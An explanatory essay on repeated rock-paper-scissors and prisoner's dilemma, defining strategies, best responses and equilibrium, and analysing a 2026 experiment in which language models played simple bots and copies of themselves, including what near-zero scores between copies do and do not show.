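# Exploitation and equilibrium play: how language models fare against simple strategies and against each other in repeated games

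## Repeated games, simple strategies and equilibrium

Game theory is the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what someone else decides. In a repeated game, the same players play a small game many times and can see all the earlier moves. Economists and biologists use such games to study competition and cooperation. In the past few years, computer scientists have also used them to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

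A player can do well in a repeated game by noticing and exploiting a pattern in the opponent's moves. A player can also play so that no opponent can exploit them. These are different abilities, and a score does not always show which one produced it. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025: three versions of Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. At rock-paper-scissors, the models won points from simple programs that followed a pattern and finished near zero against copies of themselves. Interpreting either score requires a few definitions.

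### The two games

In rock-paper-scissors, two players each pick a move without seeing the other's choice. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A win scores 1 point, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. The table shows the payoffs for the player who chooses the row.

| | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
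| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The two players' payoffs always add up to zero, which makes the game zero-sum. Each player can gain only at the other's expense, so they have nothing to cooperate about.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to inform on the other. It has two moves, cooperate and defect. With the payoffs that Georgousis and colleagues use, and the row player's points first, it looks like this:

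| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the opponent does, a player scores more in that round by defecting, getting 6 points instead of 4 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. But if both players defect, they get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by cooperating. The exact numbers differ from paper to paper, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as lone defection scores highest, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and lone cooperation. Repeated games usually also require that steady cooperation score more than taking turns at defecting. That holds here, since each player gets 8 points from two rounds of mutual cooperation, but 7 from defecting alone in one round and cooperating alone in the other.

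In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, a player has no evidence of the opponent's habits. After twenty rounds, the record will show whether the opponent favours rock or never plays the same move twice in a row. Repetition also matters in the prisoner's dilemma because the opponent can respond to earlier moves. A defection that earns 2 extra points now may lose more than that later if the opponent defects in response. In both games, a player's score is normally the sum of its payoffs over all rounds.

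### Strategies

A strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, for every possible history of the game. The history before round *t* is the list of what both players did in rounds 1 to *t* − 1. "Always play paper" is a strategy, and so is "play scissors if the opponent has just played paper twice, and otherwise play rock". A strategy specifies what the player would do even in situations that may never come up.

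One round of rock-paper-scissors can go nine ways, so ten rounds can go 9¹⁰ ways, about 3.5 billion. That is too many to list a move for each, so simple programs, or bots, follow a short rule that ignores most of the history. It is useful to sort these bots by how much of the history they use.

Many examples of strategies come from two programming competitions in repeated rock-paper-scissors that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s, with matches of 1,000 rounds. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, assembled 43 of the bots into a test set for learning systems. One of them, ROTATEBOT, repeatedly plays rock, paper, scissors in that order. This is a fixed strategy, meaning that it ignores what the opponent does. Choosing at random with equal chances is also a fixed strategy, although nobody can predict the next move.

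A reactive strategy depends almost entirely on the opponent's last move. COPYBOT, for instance, plays the move that would have beaten it. An adaptive strategy uses more of the game's history, so its response to the same last move can change during the game. FREQBOT2, for instance, plays the move that beats the opponent's most frequent choice so far. If the opponent has played rock ten times and then paper once, COPYBOT plays scissors to beat paper, while FREQBOT2 still plays paper to beat rock.

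### What "tit-for-tat" means

Tit-for-tat, the best-known reactive strategy, cooperates in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then copies the opponent's last move. Interest in it goes back to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, with 14 entries in the first and 63 in the second. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, and it won both. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays, but they also found that the original field of entries suited it unusually well.

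Experiments with language models often include an opponent called tit-for-tat, but the name does not always refer to the same strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has no cooperative move to return, so the name has to mean something else there. In the rock-paper-scissors games of Georgousis and colleagues, the "TFT" player makes the move that beats the opponent's last one. COPYBOT follows the same rule, and its name is also misleading because it does not copy the opponent's move. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, also pair models with "tit-for-tat style" partners in both rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma.

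The label "TFT" can mislead even in the prisoner's dilemma. The "TFT" player of Georgousis and colleagues chooses the move that earns the most in a single round against the opponent's last move. In this game that move is always defection, so after the first round the player defects whatever the opponent does and never rewards cooperation.

The name tit-for-tat is best kept for Rapoport's rule. It is clearer to call the rock-paper-scissors program the counter-last bot, because it counters the last move. The distinction matters because a player does best to cooperate with tit-for-tat in a long game, but to beat the counter-last bot every time.

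### Best response and equilibrium

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors it is easy to calculate when the opponent draws each move at random with the same chances in every round. Call the chances of rock, paper and scissors *r*, *p* and *s*. Then the average payoff per round is

- *s* − *p* for playing rock,
- *r* − *s* for playing paper,
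- *p* − *r* for playing scissors.

One of the competition bots, R226BOT, plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. Rock earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round against it, paper loses 0.4, and scissors breaks even. The best response is to play rock every time, which should earn about 400 points over a 1,000-round match.

In practice, the player has to estimate those percentages from the history. More generally, the player has to form an opponent model, an estimate of what the opponent will do next given what has happened so far. Choosing a best response is a separate step, and a player can get the estimate right and still choose badly.

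A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, though the repeated game can have many equilibria. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium, because at least one player could do better by switching moves. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with a one-third chance of each move.

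Why one third each? A player who mixes the moves equally earns the average of the three payoffs listed above:

⅓ × [(*s* − *p*) + (*r* − *s*) + (*p* − *r*)] = 0

Each letter appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels, whatever *r*, *p* and *s* are. The opponent can't do better by changing those chances from round to round in response to the history, because the player draws each move independently of the earlier ones. Luck affects the score in any single match, but the expected score is zero whether the opponent is a beginner, a champion or a program that has analyzed every earlier move.

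The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is zero. Choosing each move with equal probability guarantees an average payoff of zero, and no strategy can guarantee more, since the opponent may be playing the same way.

The same cancellation also prevents the player from exploiting a weak opponent. If the opponent always plays rock, then *r* is 1, the other two chances are 0, and the equal mix still earns zero on average, though paper would win every round. Riemer and colleagues use this case, with a match of 100 rounds, to argue that equilibrium play is a poor response to an opponent with obvious habits, because it gives the best result in the worst case and this opponent is far from the worst case. The competition bots give a sense of how many points equilibrium play can miss. When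 Lanctot and colleagues ran uniform random play against all 43 bots, it averaged 0.00 points per 1,000-round match, while the strongest bot, GREENBERG, averaged 288.

GREENBERG's surplus comes from exploitation, which means earning more than the equilibrium payoff by responding to a weakness in a particular opponent's strategy. Exploitability measures this weakness as the amount a strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent that is worst for it. Because the value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, a strategy's exploitability is the amount the best response to it wins. For R226BOT that is 0.4 points a round. For always-rock it is 1, the maximum, and one of the bots beat it in all 1,000 rounds. Uniform random play has an exploitability of zero.

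The equilibrium player reaches that zero because it plays each move equally often and its next move cannot be worked out from the earlier ones. ROTATEBOT also plays each move exactly a third of the time, but in a fixed cycle. Anyone who has spotted the cycle can win every round, so ROTATEBOT is as exploitable as always-rock.

The idea does not apply neatly to the prisoner's dilemma, because that game is not zero-sum. An opponent who defects in every round to hurt a player as much as possible may also do badly. Scoring less than the opponent also does not show that a player chose badly. A player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat never outscores it, but earns 4 points a round.

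### Three replies to the counter-last bot

The counter-last bot shows how exploitation works against an opponent that reacts. If the player has just played rock, the bot will play paper next, because paper beats rock.

| Player's rule | Player's next move | Bot's next move | Result for the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last move | Rock | Paper | −1 |
| Play the move that beats the last move | Paper | Paper | 0 |
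| Play the move that the last move beats | Scissors | Paper | +1 |

The same holds if the last move was paper or scissors, because each move beats one of the other two and loses to the other. A player who repeats one move loses every round after the first. A player who always switches to the move that beats their last one plays rock, paper, scissors, rock, and ties every round after the first.LGoing the other way, rock, scissors, paper, rock, wins every round after the first. In a match of 24 rounds, that gives 23 wins plus the result of the opening round, when the bot has no earlier move to counter. Uniform random play has an expected net score of zero in the same match.

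To find the bot's pattern, a player has to compare each of its moves with their own previous move. Counting the bot's moves alone is not enough, because against a player who cycles steadily through rock, paper and scissors, the bot plays each equally often, as it would in equilibrium.

Once the player has found the bot's rule, the bot is easy to plan against. It is just as beatable in the next round whatever move the player makes, so winning the current round never prevents a later win.

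## High scores against simple bots, near zero between models: a 2026 experiment

Rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma appear in so many textbooks that a language model could play either game well from memory. Georgousis and colleagues tried to separate recall from reasoning by running both games in their ordinary form and then in altered forms where the textbook answer no longer works. In the ordinary games, the models scored high against bots and near zero against each other, and the altered games help to explain this contrast.

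### Models, prompts and opponents

Two of the six models ran both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. That made eight variants: Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and the July 2024 version of Mistral Large.

Every model received the rules, the payoffs and an instruction to maximize its points. Before each round, it also saw all earlier moves and payoffs. The instructions described the opponent only as another player, so a model had to infer from the history whether it faced a bot.

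The experiment used three basic prompts. With the plain prompt (zero-shot), the model only had to give a move. With the step-by-step prompt (chain-of-thought), it had to analyze the opponent's behaviour and reason before choosing. With the perspectives prompt (solo performance prompting), it had to consider several possible strategies first. Each prompt also had a self-consistency version, in which the model answered several times each round and its most common answer became its move.

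A match lasted 24 rounds in rock-paper-scissors and 16 in the prisoner's dilemma. Each combination of model, prompt and opponent played five matches, or two with self-consistency. Three of the opponents were copies of the same model, one for each basic prompt. The other four were bots:

| Bot | In rock-paper-scissors | In the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium bot | Picks each move with equal chances | Always defects |
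| Pattern bot | Repeats a fixed cycle of moves | Alternates between cooperating and defecting |
| Most-frequent-move bot | Plays the best reply to the opponent's most common move so far | Same rule, which leads to defection |
| "Tit-for-tat" bot | Plays the best reply to the opponent's last move, which makes it the counter-last bot | Same rule, which leads to defection |

### Scores in rock-paper-scissors

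A player who wins every round of a match scores 24. The table shows average scores for four of the models with the plain and step-by-step prompts, without self-consistency. In the last column, the opponent is a copy of the model with the same prompt.

| Model and prompt | Pattern bot | Counter-last bot | Most-frequent-move bot | Equilibrium bot | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain | 13.6 | 4.8 | 8.8 | −2.0 | 1.4 |
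| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, step-by-step | 19.6 | 20.2 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, plain | 5.8 | 14.6 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1, step-by-step | 12.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 4.4 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, plain | 14.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step-by-step | 19.0 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large, plain | 20.8 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large, step-by-step | −1.0 | 16.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −4.2 |

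The expected score against the equilibrium bot is always zero, so scores against it show how much results vary by chance. Each round is a win, a tie or a loss with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 4 points for a single match score and about 1.8 for the average of five matches. Across all models and prompts, the averages against this bot ranged from −4.0 to 7.0, and the 7.0 came from only two matches.

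Scores of 15 or 20 against the pattern bot and the counter-last bot are far outside that range. Most scores between copies are inside it, although a few pairings with different prompts ended as far apart as −19.5 and 20.5.

Scores against the most-frequent-move bot were usually positive but modest. No model averaged more than 15.5, although a player who understood the bot's rule could win most rounds. If rock is the player's most common move, the bot will play paper, so the player can win with scissors until scissors becomes almost as common as rock, and then adjust. The models may have earned some of their points without understanding the rule. If the bot breaks ties at random, a player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors can expect to gain about 4 points in 24 rounds.

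With the plain prompt, Llama 3.3 averaged 1.0 against the counter-last bot and Mistral Large averaged 0.8. A player who knew the bot's rule would win at least 23 of the 24 rounds. Adding self-consistency did not help. With it, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored exactly 0.0 in both of their matches.

The three models that scored exactly zero twice each more likely tied every round than won and lost equally often. It would be quite a coincidence for all three to break even exactly both times. This is an inference from the totals, and Georgousis and colleagues do not report it. Repeatedly playing rock, paper and scissors in that order ties the counter-last bot. If these models were doing that, they were following a fixed sequence and not responding to the bot.

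### How a habit can beat a pattern

The same habit could produce a very high score against the pattern bot. Suppose that the bot repeats rock, paper, scissors, and that the player goes through the moves in the same order without looking at what the bot does. The result then depends entirely on the player's opening move:

| Player's opening move | Player's sequence | Bot's sequence | Score after 24 rounds |
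|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Paper, scissors, rock, … | Rock, paper, scissors, … | 24 |
| Rock | Rock, paper, scissors, … | Rock, paper, scissors, … | 0 |
| Scissors | Scissors, rock, paper, … | Rock, paper, scissors, … | −24 |

A player who opens with paper wins every round without detecting any pattern, so the score alone doesn't show whether a player has spotted the pattern and worked out how to beat it.

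Llama 3.3's scores show signs of such all-or-nothing results. With the plain prompt, it averaged 14.8 against the pattern bot, with a standard deviation of 12.6 between matches. Three matches at 24 and two at 1 would produce these figures. With self-consistency, it played the bot only twice, and the average of 12.5 and standard deviation of 16.3 mean that it scored 1 in one match and won every round of the other, for a score of 24.

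A perfect score is also suspicious because a player can't detect a three-move cycle before it starts to repeat in round four. A player choosing at random has a 1 in 27 chance of winning the first three rounds. Mistral Large won all 24 rounds in both of its matches with the plain prompt and self-consistency, so at least its opening wins came from something other than detecting the cycle.

A player that has to detect the bot's pattern during play should usually miss out on a few points at the start. Under some prompts, several Claude variants scored exactly 21 in every match, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and the step-by-step prompt. A player would score 21 by tying the first three rounds, while the bot goes through its cycle once, and then winning the other 21. The totals don't prove that the matches went this way, but a score of 21 is better evidence of detection than a score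 of 24.

The step-by-step prompt raised Mistral Large's score from 0.8 to 16.0 against the counter-last bot but lowered it from 20.8 to −1.0 against the pattern bot. If the model had been beating the pattern bot through analysis, a request for more analysis should not have erased its gains. More likely, the prompt disrupted a habit that happened to work against the pattern bot but not against the counter-last bot.

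Other researchers have seen models favour certain moves. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, tested GPT-4o mini and found its moves far from random. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes a 40-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which the researchers renamed the moves because models tend to prefer some labels, such as the number 1, to others. Neither study shows that Mistral Large or Llama 3.3 was following a cycle, but both make it reasonable to suspect a built-in preference.

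### Renamed and re-priced games

Georgousis and colleagues used the altered games to test this suspicion. In the renamed version of rock-paper-scissors, they switched the labels so that rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock, but left the game otherwise the same. In the rescored version, the usual rules hold, but a win by paper over rock is worth 3 points instead of 1, so the equal mix is no longer the equilibrium. A final version combines both changes.

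A player who wins every round against the pattern bot scores 24 in the ordinary and renamed games. In the other two the maximum is 40, because a third of the wins are worth 3 points. These were the average scores against that bot:

| Model and prompt | Ordinary | Re-priced | Renamed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, step-by-step | 19.6 | 34.6 | 18.4 | 33.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain | 13.6 | 35.0 | −12.4 | −13.4 |
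| Claude Sonnet 4, step-by-step | 19.6 | 31.8 | 15.8 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, step-by-step | 12.4 | 14.8 | −4.0 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step-by-step | 19.0 | 37.0 | −8.2 | −8.8 |
| Mistral Large, plain with self-consistency | 24.0 | 20.5 | −11.5 | −40.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the step-by-step prompt did almost as well under the new names as under the old ones. To do that, it had to anticipate the bot's move and choose a reply using the rules it had just read. This is the strongest evidence in the experiment that a model found a pattern and exploited it, but it applies only to the model with this prompt. With the plain prompt, the same model fell from 13.6 to −12.4.

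Mistral Large went from winning every round of the ordinary game to losing every round when both changes applied. Its average of −11.5 in the renamed game comes from two matches, with scores of −24 and 1. A player that guessed would almost never lose 24 rounds in a row. Its moves have to track the bot's, just as they do for a player who wins 24 in a row. If the bot's sequence stays the same, moves that win every round under the usual rules lose every round when the rules are reversed.

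A model could also lose every round by predicting the bot's next move correctly and then choosing the move that would beat it in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Georgousis and colleagues suggest something like this when they attribute the drop in scores to memorized associations between the names. This may well be what happened to Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which scored −20 and −21 in the renamed game with the step-by-step prompt and self-consistency. Those scores look like the reverse of the 21 points that other Claude models earned in the ordinary game.

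For Mistral Large, a habit seems more likely to be at least part of the explanation, because it lost from the opening round, when it had no earlier moves to predict from. Either way, its 24 points in the ordinary game do not show that it could find a pattern and work out the right reply from the rules.

A perfect score does not rule out real detection either. Claude Sonnet 4 also won all 24 rounds in both matches with the plain prompt and self-consistency, and still averaged 17.0 in the renamed game, so it may have combined a lucky opening with real detection.

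The counter-last bot provides another test of whether the models play a fixed cycle. Under the reversed rules, a player who keeps cycling through rock, paper, scissors should beat this bot in every round after the first, instead of tying. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.3 improved from 1.0 to 4.8 and Mistral Large from 0.8 to 8.4. Both scores rose as expected but remained far short of 23 points. The models can't have kept to one rigid cycle throughout, so the habit explains only part of their behaviour.

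Georgousis and colleagues regard changing the payoffs as a harder test than changing the names, which is reasonable if the question is whether a model can adapt to new incentives. But changing the payoffs does little to show whether a model has detected the bot's pattern or is playing from habit, because each move still beats the same move as before, and a sequence that won every round still wins every round. With the plain prompt, Mistral Large averaged 34.8 out of 40 against the pattern bot in the game with changed payoffs, but −12.4 out of 24 in the renamed game.

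The paper interprets success in the ordinary game as coming "more by opponent exploitation than by equilibrium play". Equilibrium play can't explain the success, because it earns nothing on average against any of these bots. Some of the high scores do reflect exploitation, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the step-by-step prompt. Others may be accidental, since a player whose habit happens to score well against a bot's pattern isn't exploiting the bot unless it is responding to that pattern.

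### The pattern reverses in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, several models did much better against copies of themselves than against most of the bots. These are the average totals over 16 rounds with the plain prompt:

| Model | Copy of itself | Equilibrium bot | Pattern bot | Most-frequent-move bot | "Tit-for-tat" bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0 | 30.0 | 54.8 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
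| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 29.6 | 52.0 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 24.2 | 53.8 | 26.0 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 62.6 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32.0 | 32.0 | 63.4 | 35.2 | 35.8 |

Two players who cooperate in every round earn 4 points a round, or 64 in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, both variants of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 scored 64 against copies of themselves in every match, whatever the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking scored 32 against its copy with the plain prompt, which is what two players get by defecting in every round.

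A low total against a bot can still be close to the best possible score. The equilibrium bot always defects, so the most anyone can earn from it is 2 points a round, or 32 in total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30 because it cooperated twice and lost 1 point each time. Mistral Large scored 24.2 because it kept cooperating in about half of the rounds, even though the bot never did.

The "tit-for-tat" bot, which always defects after the first round, keeps totals low too. A player can earn 6 points in the first round, if the bot happens to cooperate, and at most 2 in each of the other 15, for a maximum of 36. A player who always cooperated would get at most 19, compared with 64 against real tit-for-tat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 30.4 against this bot because it loses a few points by cooperating early. It could not have sustained mutual cooperation with a bot that defects in every later round.

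The best plan against the pattern bot is to defect in every round, which earns 6 points when the bot cooperates and 2 when it defects. Over 16 rounds that also comes to 64, so Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking earned about as much by always defecting against the pattern bot as Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned by always cooperating with its copy. Claude Sonnet 4 did not need to predict the bot's alternation, since defecting is the best reply whether the bot cooperates or defects. A high score against the pattern bot is therefore weak evidence in this game too that a model detected the pattern.

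The models that cooperated most with their copies tended to earn less from the pattern bot, while those that defected most tended to earn more from it. The two sets of scores partly reflect how willing each model was to cooperate, so they don't rank the models on a single scale of strategic skill.

### The altered dilemmas and their captions

Georgousis and colleagues altered the prisoner's dilemma in similar ways. One version kept the payoffs but renamed the moves "stag" and "hare". Another kept the original move names but used the payoffs of the stag hunt, a game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In that version, two cooperators earn 6 points each, a lone defector earns 4, two defectors earn 2 each and a lone cooperator earns 1, so a player whose partner cooperates scores more by cooperating too. A third version combined both changes.

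In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, the captions of two results tables appear to have been swapped. The table for the renamed dilemma shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scoring 96 against copies of itself, and a companion table shows it cooperating in every round. Over 16 rounds, two steady cooperators would each get 64 points under the dilemma's payoffs and 96 under stag hunt payoffs. The table for the version with both changes shows totals of 64 where steady cooperation should earn 96.

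The error affects the conclusions because the paper's discussion follows the captions. It reports that new names alone made many models more cooperative towards the bots, and that the version with both changes resembled the ordinary dilemma. Both findings would be surprising. If the captions are swapped, the results are unsurprising, because the game with the old payoffs resembles the ordinary dilemma and the games with stag hunt payoffs produce more cooperation.

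On that reading, renaming made little difference to the strongest cooperators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and Llama 3.3 still scored 64 against every copy of themselves, while Mistral Large fell from 61.4 to 52.6 with the plain prompt. The caption problem doesn't affect the version that changed only the payoffs. In that version, both variants of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 96 against all of their copies, but DeepSeek R1 averaged only 43.8 with the plain prompt and often kept defecting after that had stopped being the best reply to cooperation.

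The stag hunt payoffs also change what the "tit-for-tat" bot does. The best reply to cooperation is now cooperation, and the best reply to defection is still defection, so after the opening round the bot copies its opponent's last move, as genuine tit-for-tat does. As a result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2's scores differed widely between two matches with the step-by-step prompt and self-consistency. It scored 96 in the match where the players settled into cooperation and 35 in the one where they defected almost throughout.

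### Few matches and an unclear word limit

Two or five matches are very few for scores that vary this much. With the plain prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 13.6 against the pattern bot, but the standard deviation between matches was 12.5, so the average is a poor guide to the next match. For each version of each game, the experiment produced 336 averages, from eight model variants, six ways of prompting and seven opponents. Some are bound to look striking by chance. Differences that recur across prompts and opponents are more reliable than any single figure, including the 24 and −40 for Mistral Large.

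It is also unclear how much the models could reason. Georgousis and colleagues state a limit of 50 output tokens, or roughly 35 to 40 words, which would leave a model little room to analyze twenty rounds of history when asked to think step by step. A low score could therefore reflect the limit more than the model's ability.

The limit is hard to reconcile with the reported efficiency figures. With the step-by-step prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 averaged about 48 points a match in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and earned about 9 points per thousand tokens, which implies more than 300 tokens a round. Either the token count includes text the model read as well as text it wrote, or the limit did not apply to all of its reasoning. Until we know which, we can't tell from the experiment how much these models would gain from longer reasoning.

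## What a near-zero score between two models shows

When Georgousis and colleagues had models play rock-paper-scissors against copies of themselves, most of the average scores were close to zero. Equilibrium play would produce the same result, so it is tempting to reason as follows:

1. A player who follows the equilibrium strategy scores zero on average.
2. Language models score close to zero on average against each other.
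3. Therefore, language models follow the equilibrium strategy or something close to it.

Both premises are roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because players who stray from equilibrium can also score zero. Every strategy, including always playing rock, has an expected score of zero against a copy of itself.

### Why every strategy scores zero against its copy

Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric (the rules treat both players alike) and zero-sum, and the proof uses only these two facts. Here, *v*(A, B) is the average score that strategy A earns in a match against strategy B.

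- Because the game is zero-sum, B's average score is −*v*(A, B).
- Because the game is symmetric, B's average score is also *v*(B, A).

So *v*(B, A) = −*v*(A, B). If B is a copy of A, this becomes *v*(A, A) = −*v*(A, A), so *v*(A, A) = 0.

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) includes this result as a lemma. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves that two copies of a strategy have the same expected total in games with many steps. If the game is zero-sum, both totals must be zero.

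The proof covers strategies that remember earlier rounds, learn from them or choose at random, but it requires both copies to have the same instructions and to receive the history in the same form, each from its own side.

The result also applies only to averages, so a single match can still be lopsided. Georgousis and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to their answers. Two copies of a model can therefore open with different moves. Their later moves then respond to different histories, and one copy may outscore the other.

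Two players who always choose rock tie all 24 rounds of a match, so the most exploitable strategy in the game gets the same score against a copy of itself as the equilibrium strategy does.

### When the prompts or the models differ

If the two players follow different strategies, the proof shows only that one player's expected score is the negative of the other's. That score can be anything from −24 to 24. A lasting advantage for one side shows that neither player is choosing uniformly at random, because if either did, the expected score would be zero.

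Mistral Large with the plain prompt, for example, averaged exactly 0.0 against a copy with the same prompt, but −10.6 against a copy with the perspectives prompt. In a separate set of matches, the perspectives version averaged 9.2 against the plain one. Across the ten matches between the two versions, the plain one lost by an average of 9.9 points.

If the plain version had chosen uniformly at random, its average score over ten matches would have had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The 9.9-point gap is nearly eight times that, too large to explain as a lucky result picked from a large table. The plain version's score of zero against a copy of itself did not reveal a weakness that the same model could exploit with a different prompt.

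Averaging over many pairings can also hide such weaknesses. Mistral Large's three basic prompts form nine pairings, with average scores from −10.6 to 9.2, but the mean of all nine is only 0.8. A mean near zero is to be expected, because one version's gains are another's losses.

The same happens in a tournament between different models. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), each of six language models played rock-paper-scissors against itself and the other five, with 50 rounds per pairing. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the average over all players is always zero, however badly they play. Only the scores of individual models or pairings can show whether anyone was exploited.

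### Four ways to average zero

A near-zero average between copies can come about in at least four ways:

| What the copies do | Ties in 24 rounds | Spread of scores between matches |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose uniformly at random | About 8 | Standard deviation of about 4 |
| Both follow the same habit and make the same moves | Nearly all | Close to 0 |
| One exploits the other, but not always the same one | Varies | Well above 4 |
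| Each reacts to the other, and the gains cancel out | Varies | Can be close to 0 |

The last case is easiest to see with two counter-last bots. Suppose one opens with rock and the other with scissors, so the first bot wins. Next, the first bot plays rock to beat scissors, while the second plays paper to beat rock, so the second bot wins. They keep alternating wins, so after 24 rounds the score is zero, even though both bots are completely predictable.

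Only the first case is equilibrium play. In the others, the copies may be highly exploitable even though they score near zero against each other.

### What the spread of scores shows

The average is zero in all four cases, but the spread between matches is not the same. The standard deviation of 4 points for uniform random play, mentioned earlier, comes from the payoffs in each round. Their mean is 0, so the variance is the average of the squared payoffs:

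(1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 2/3

The rounds are independent, so their variances add. Over 24 rounds the variance is 24 × 2/3 = 16, and the standard deviation is √16 = 4. Frequent ties make the spread smaller, because most rounds then add nothing to the score, while long winning or losing streaks make it larger.

Matches against the equilibrium bot can be used to check this calculation, which holds even if only one player chooses uniformly at random. Leaving out self-consistency, there were 24 sets of five matches against this bot, one for each combination of model variant and basic prompt. The standard deviations of these sets ranged from 1.5 to 6.4, and the pooled standard deviation was 4.1, almost exactly as predicted.

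The 24 sets of matches between copies with the same prompt look very different. Their pooled standard deviation is 8.6, and individual sets range from 1.4 to 16.9. These are some of them:

| Model and prompt | Average score against its copy | Standard deviation | Chi-square value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, perspectives | −7.6 | 16.9 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, plain | 6.6 | 13.5 | 45.6 |
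| Mistral Large, perspectives | 7.0 | 13.2 | 43.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, plain | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, plain | −0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral Large, plain | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The last column is a standard test of whether a spread is larger or smaller than expected. It multiplies the observed variance by the number of matches minus one, then divides by the expected variance. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 that is

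4 × 13.5² / 16 ≈ 45.6

With five matches, uniform random play would give a value between about 0.5 and 11.1 in 95% of cases. The value of 45.6 is far above that range, so these two copies were not choosing uniformly at random.

The low values are less conclusive. The 95% range covers standard deviations from about 1.4 to 6.7, so Llama 3.3's 1.8 is inside it and Mistral Large's 1.4 is at its edge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking has a standard deviation of 3.6, close to the expected 4, but this doesn't establish that it was playing randomly, because with only five matches the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10.

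Eleven of the 24 sets between models and their copies have a standard deviation above 6.7, when chance alone should produce fewer than one. None of the 24 sets against the equilibrium bot exceeds that. So at least some of the models were not playing the equilibrium against their copies, even though most of their averages were near zero.

### Counting the ties

The spread alone doesn't show whether the models share a habit or their gains cancel out. Knowing how many rounds were ties would help distinguish the two. Georgousis and colleagues don't report ties, but we can calculate a minimum from another of their measures.

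They call this measure opponent comprehension. It is the earliest round from which the model does at least as well as its opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds, or 25 if there is no such round. A model can get a good result without understanding its opponent, because a tie counts as doing at least as well. Two players who always chose rock would both get the best possible result, 1. But a result of 1 means the model lost at most two of the 24 rounds.

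For Llama 3.3 with the plain prompt, the measure averaged 5.8 with a standard deviation of 10.7. The only five whole numbers that fit are four 1s and a 25, so the model lost at most two rounds in four of the matches. Its scores were close to zero, so it can't have won many either. At least 18 of the 24 rounds in each of those matches must have been ties, compared with about 8 under uniform random play.

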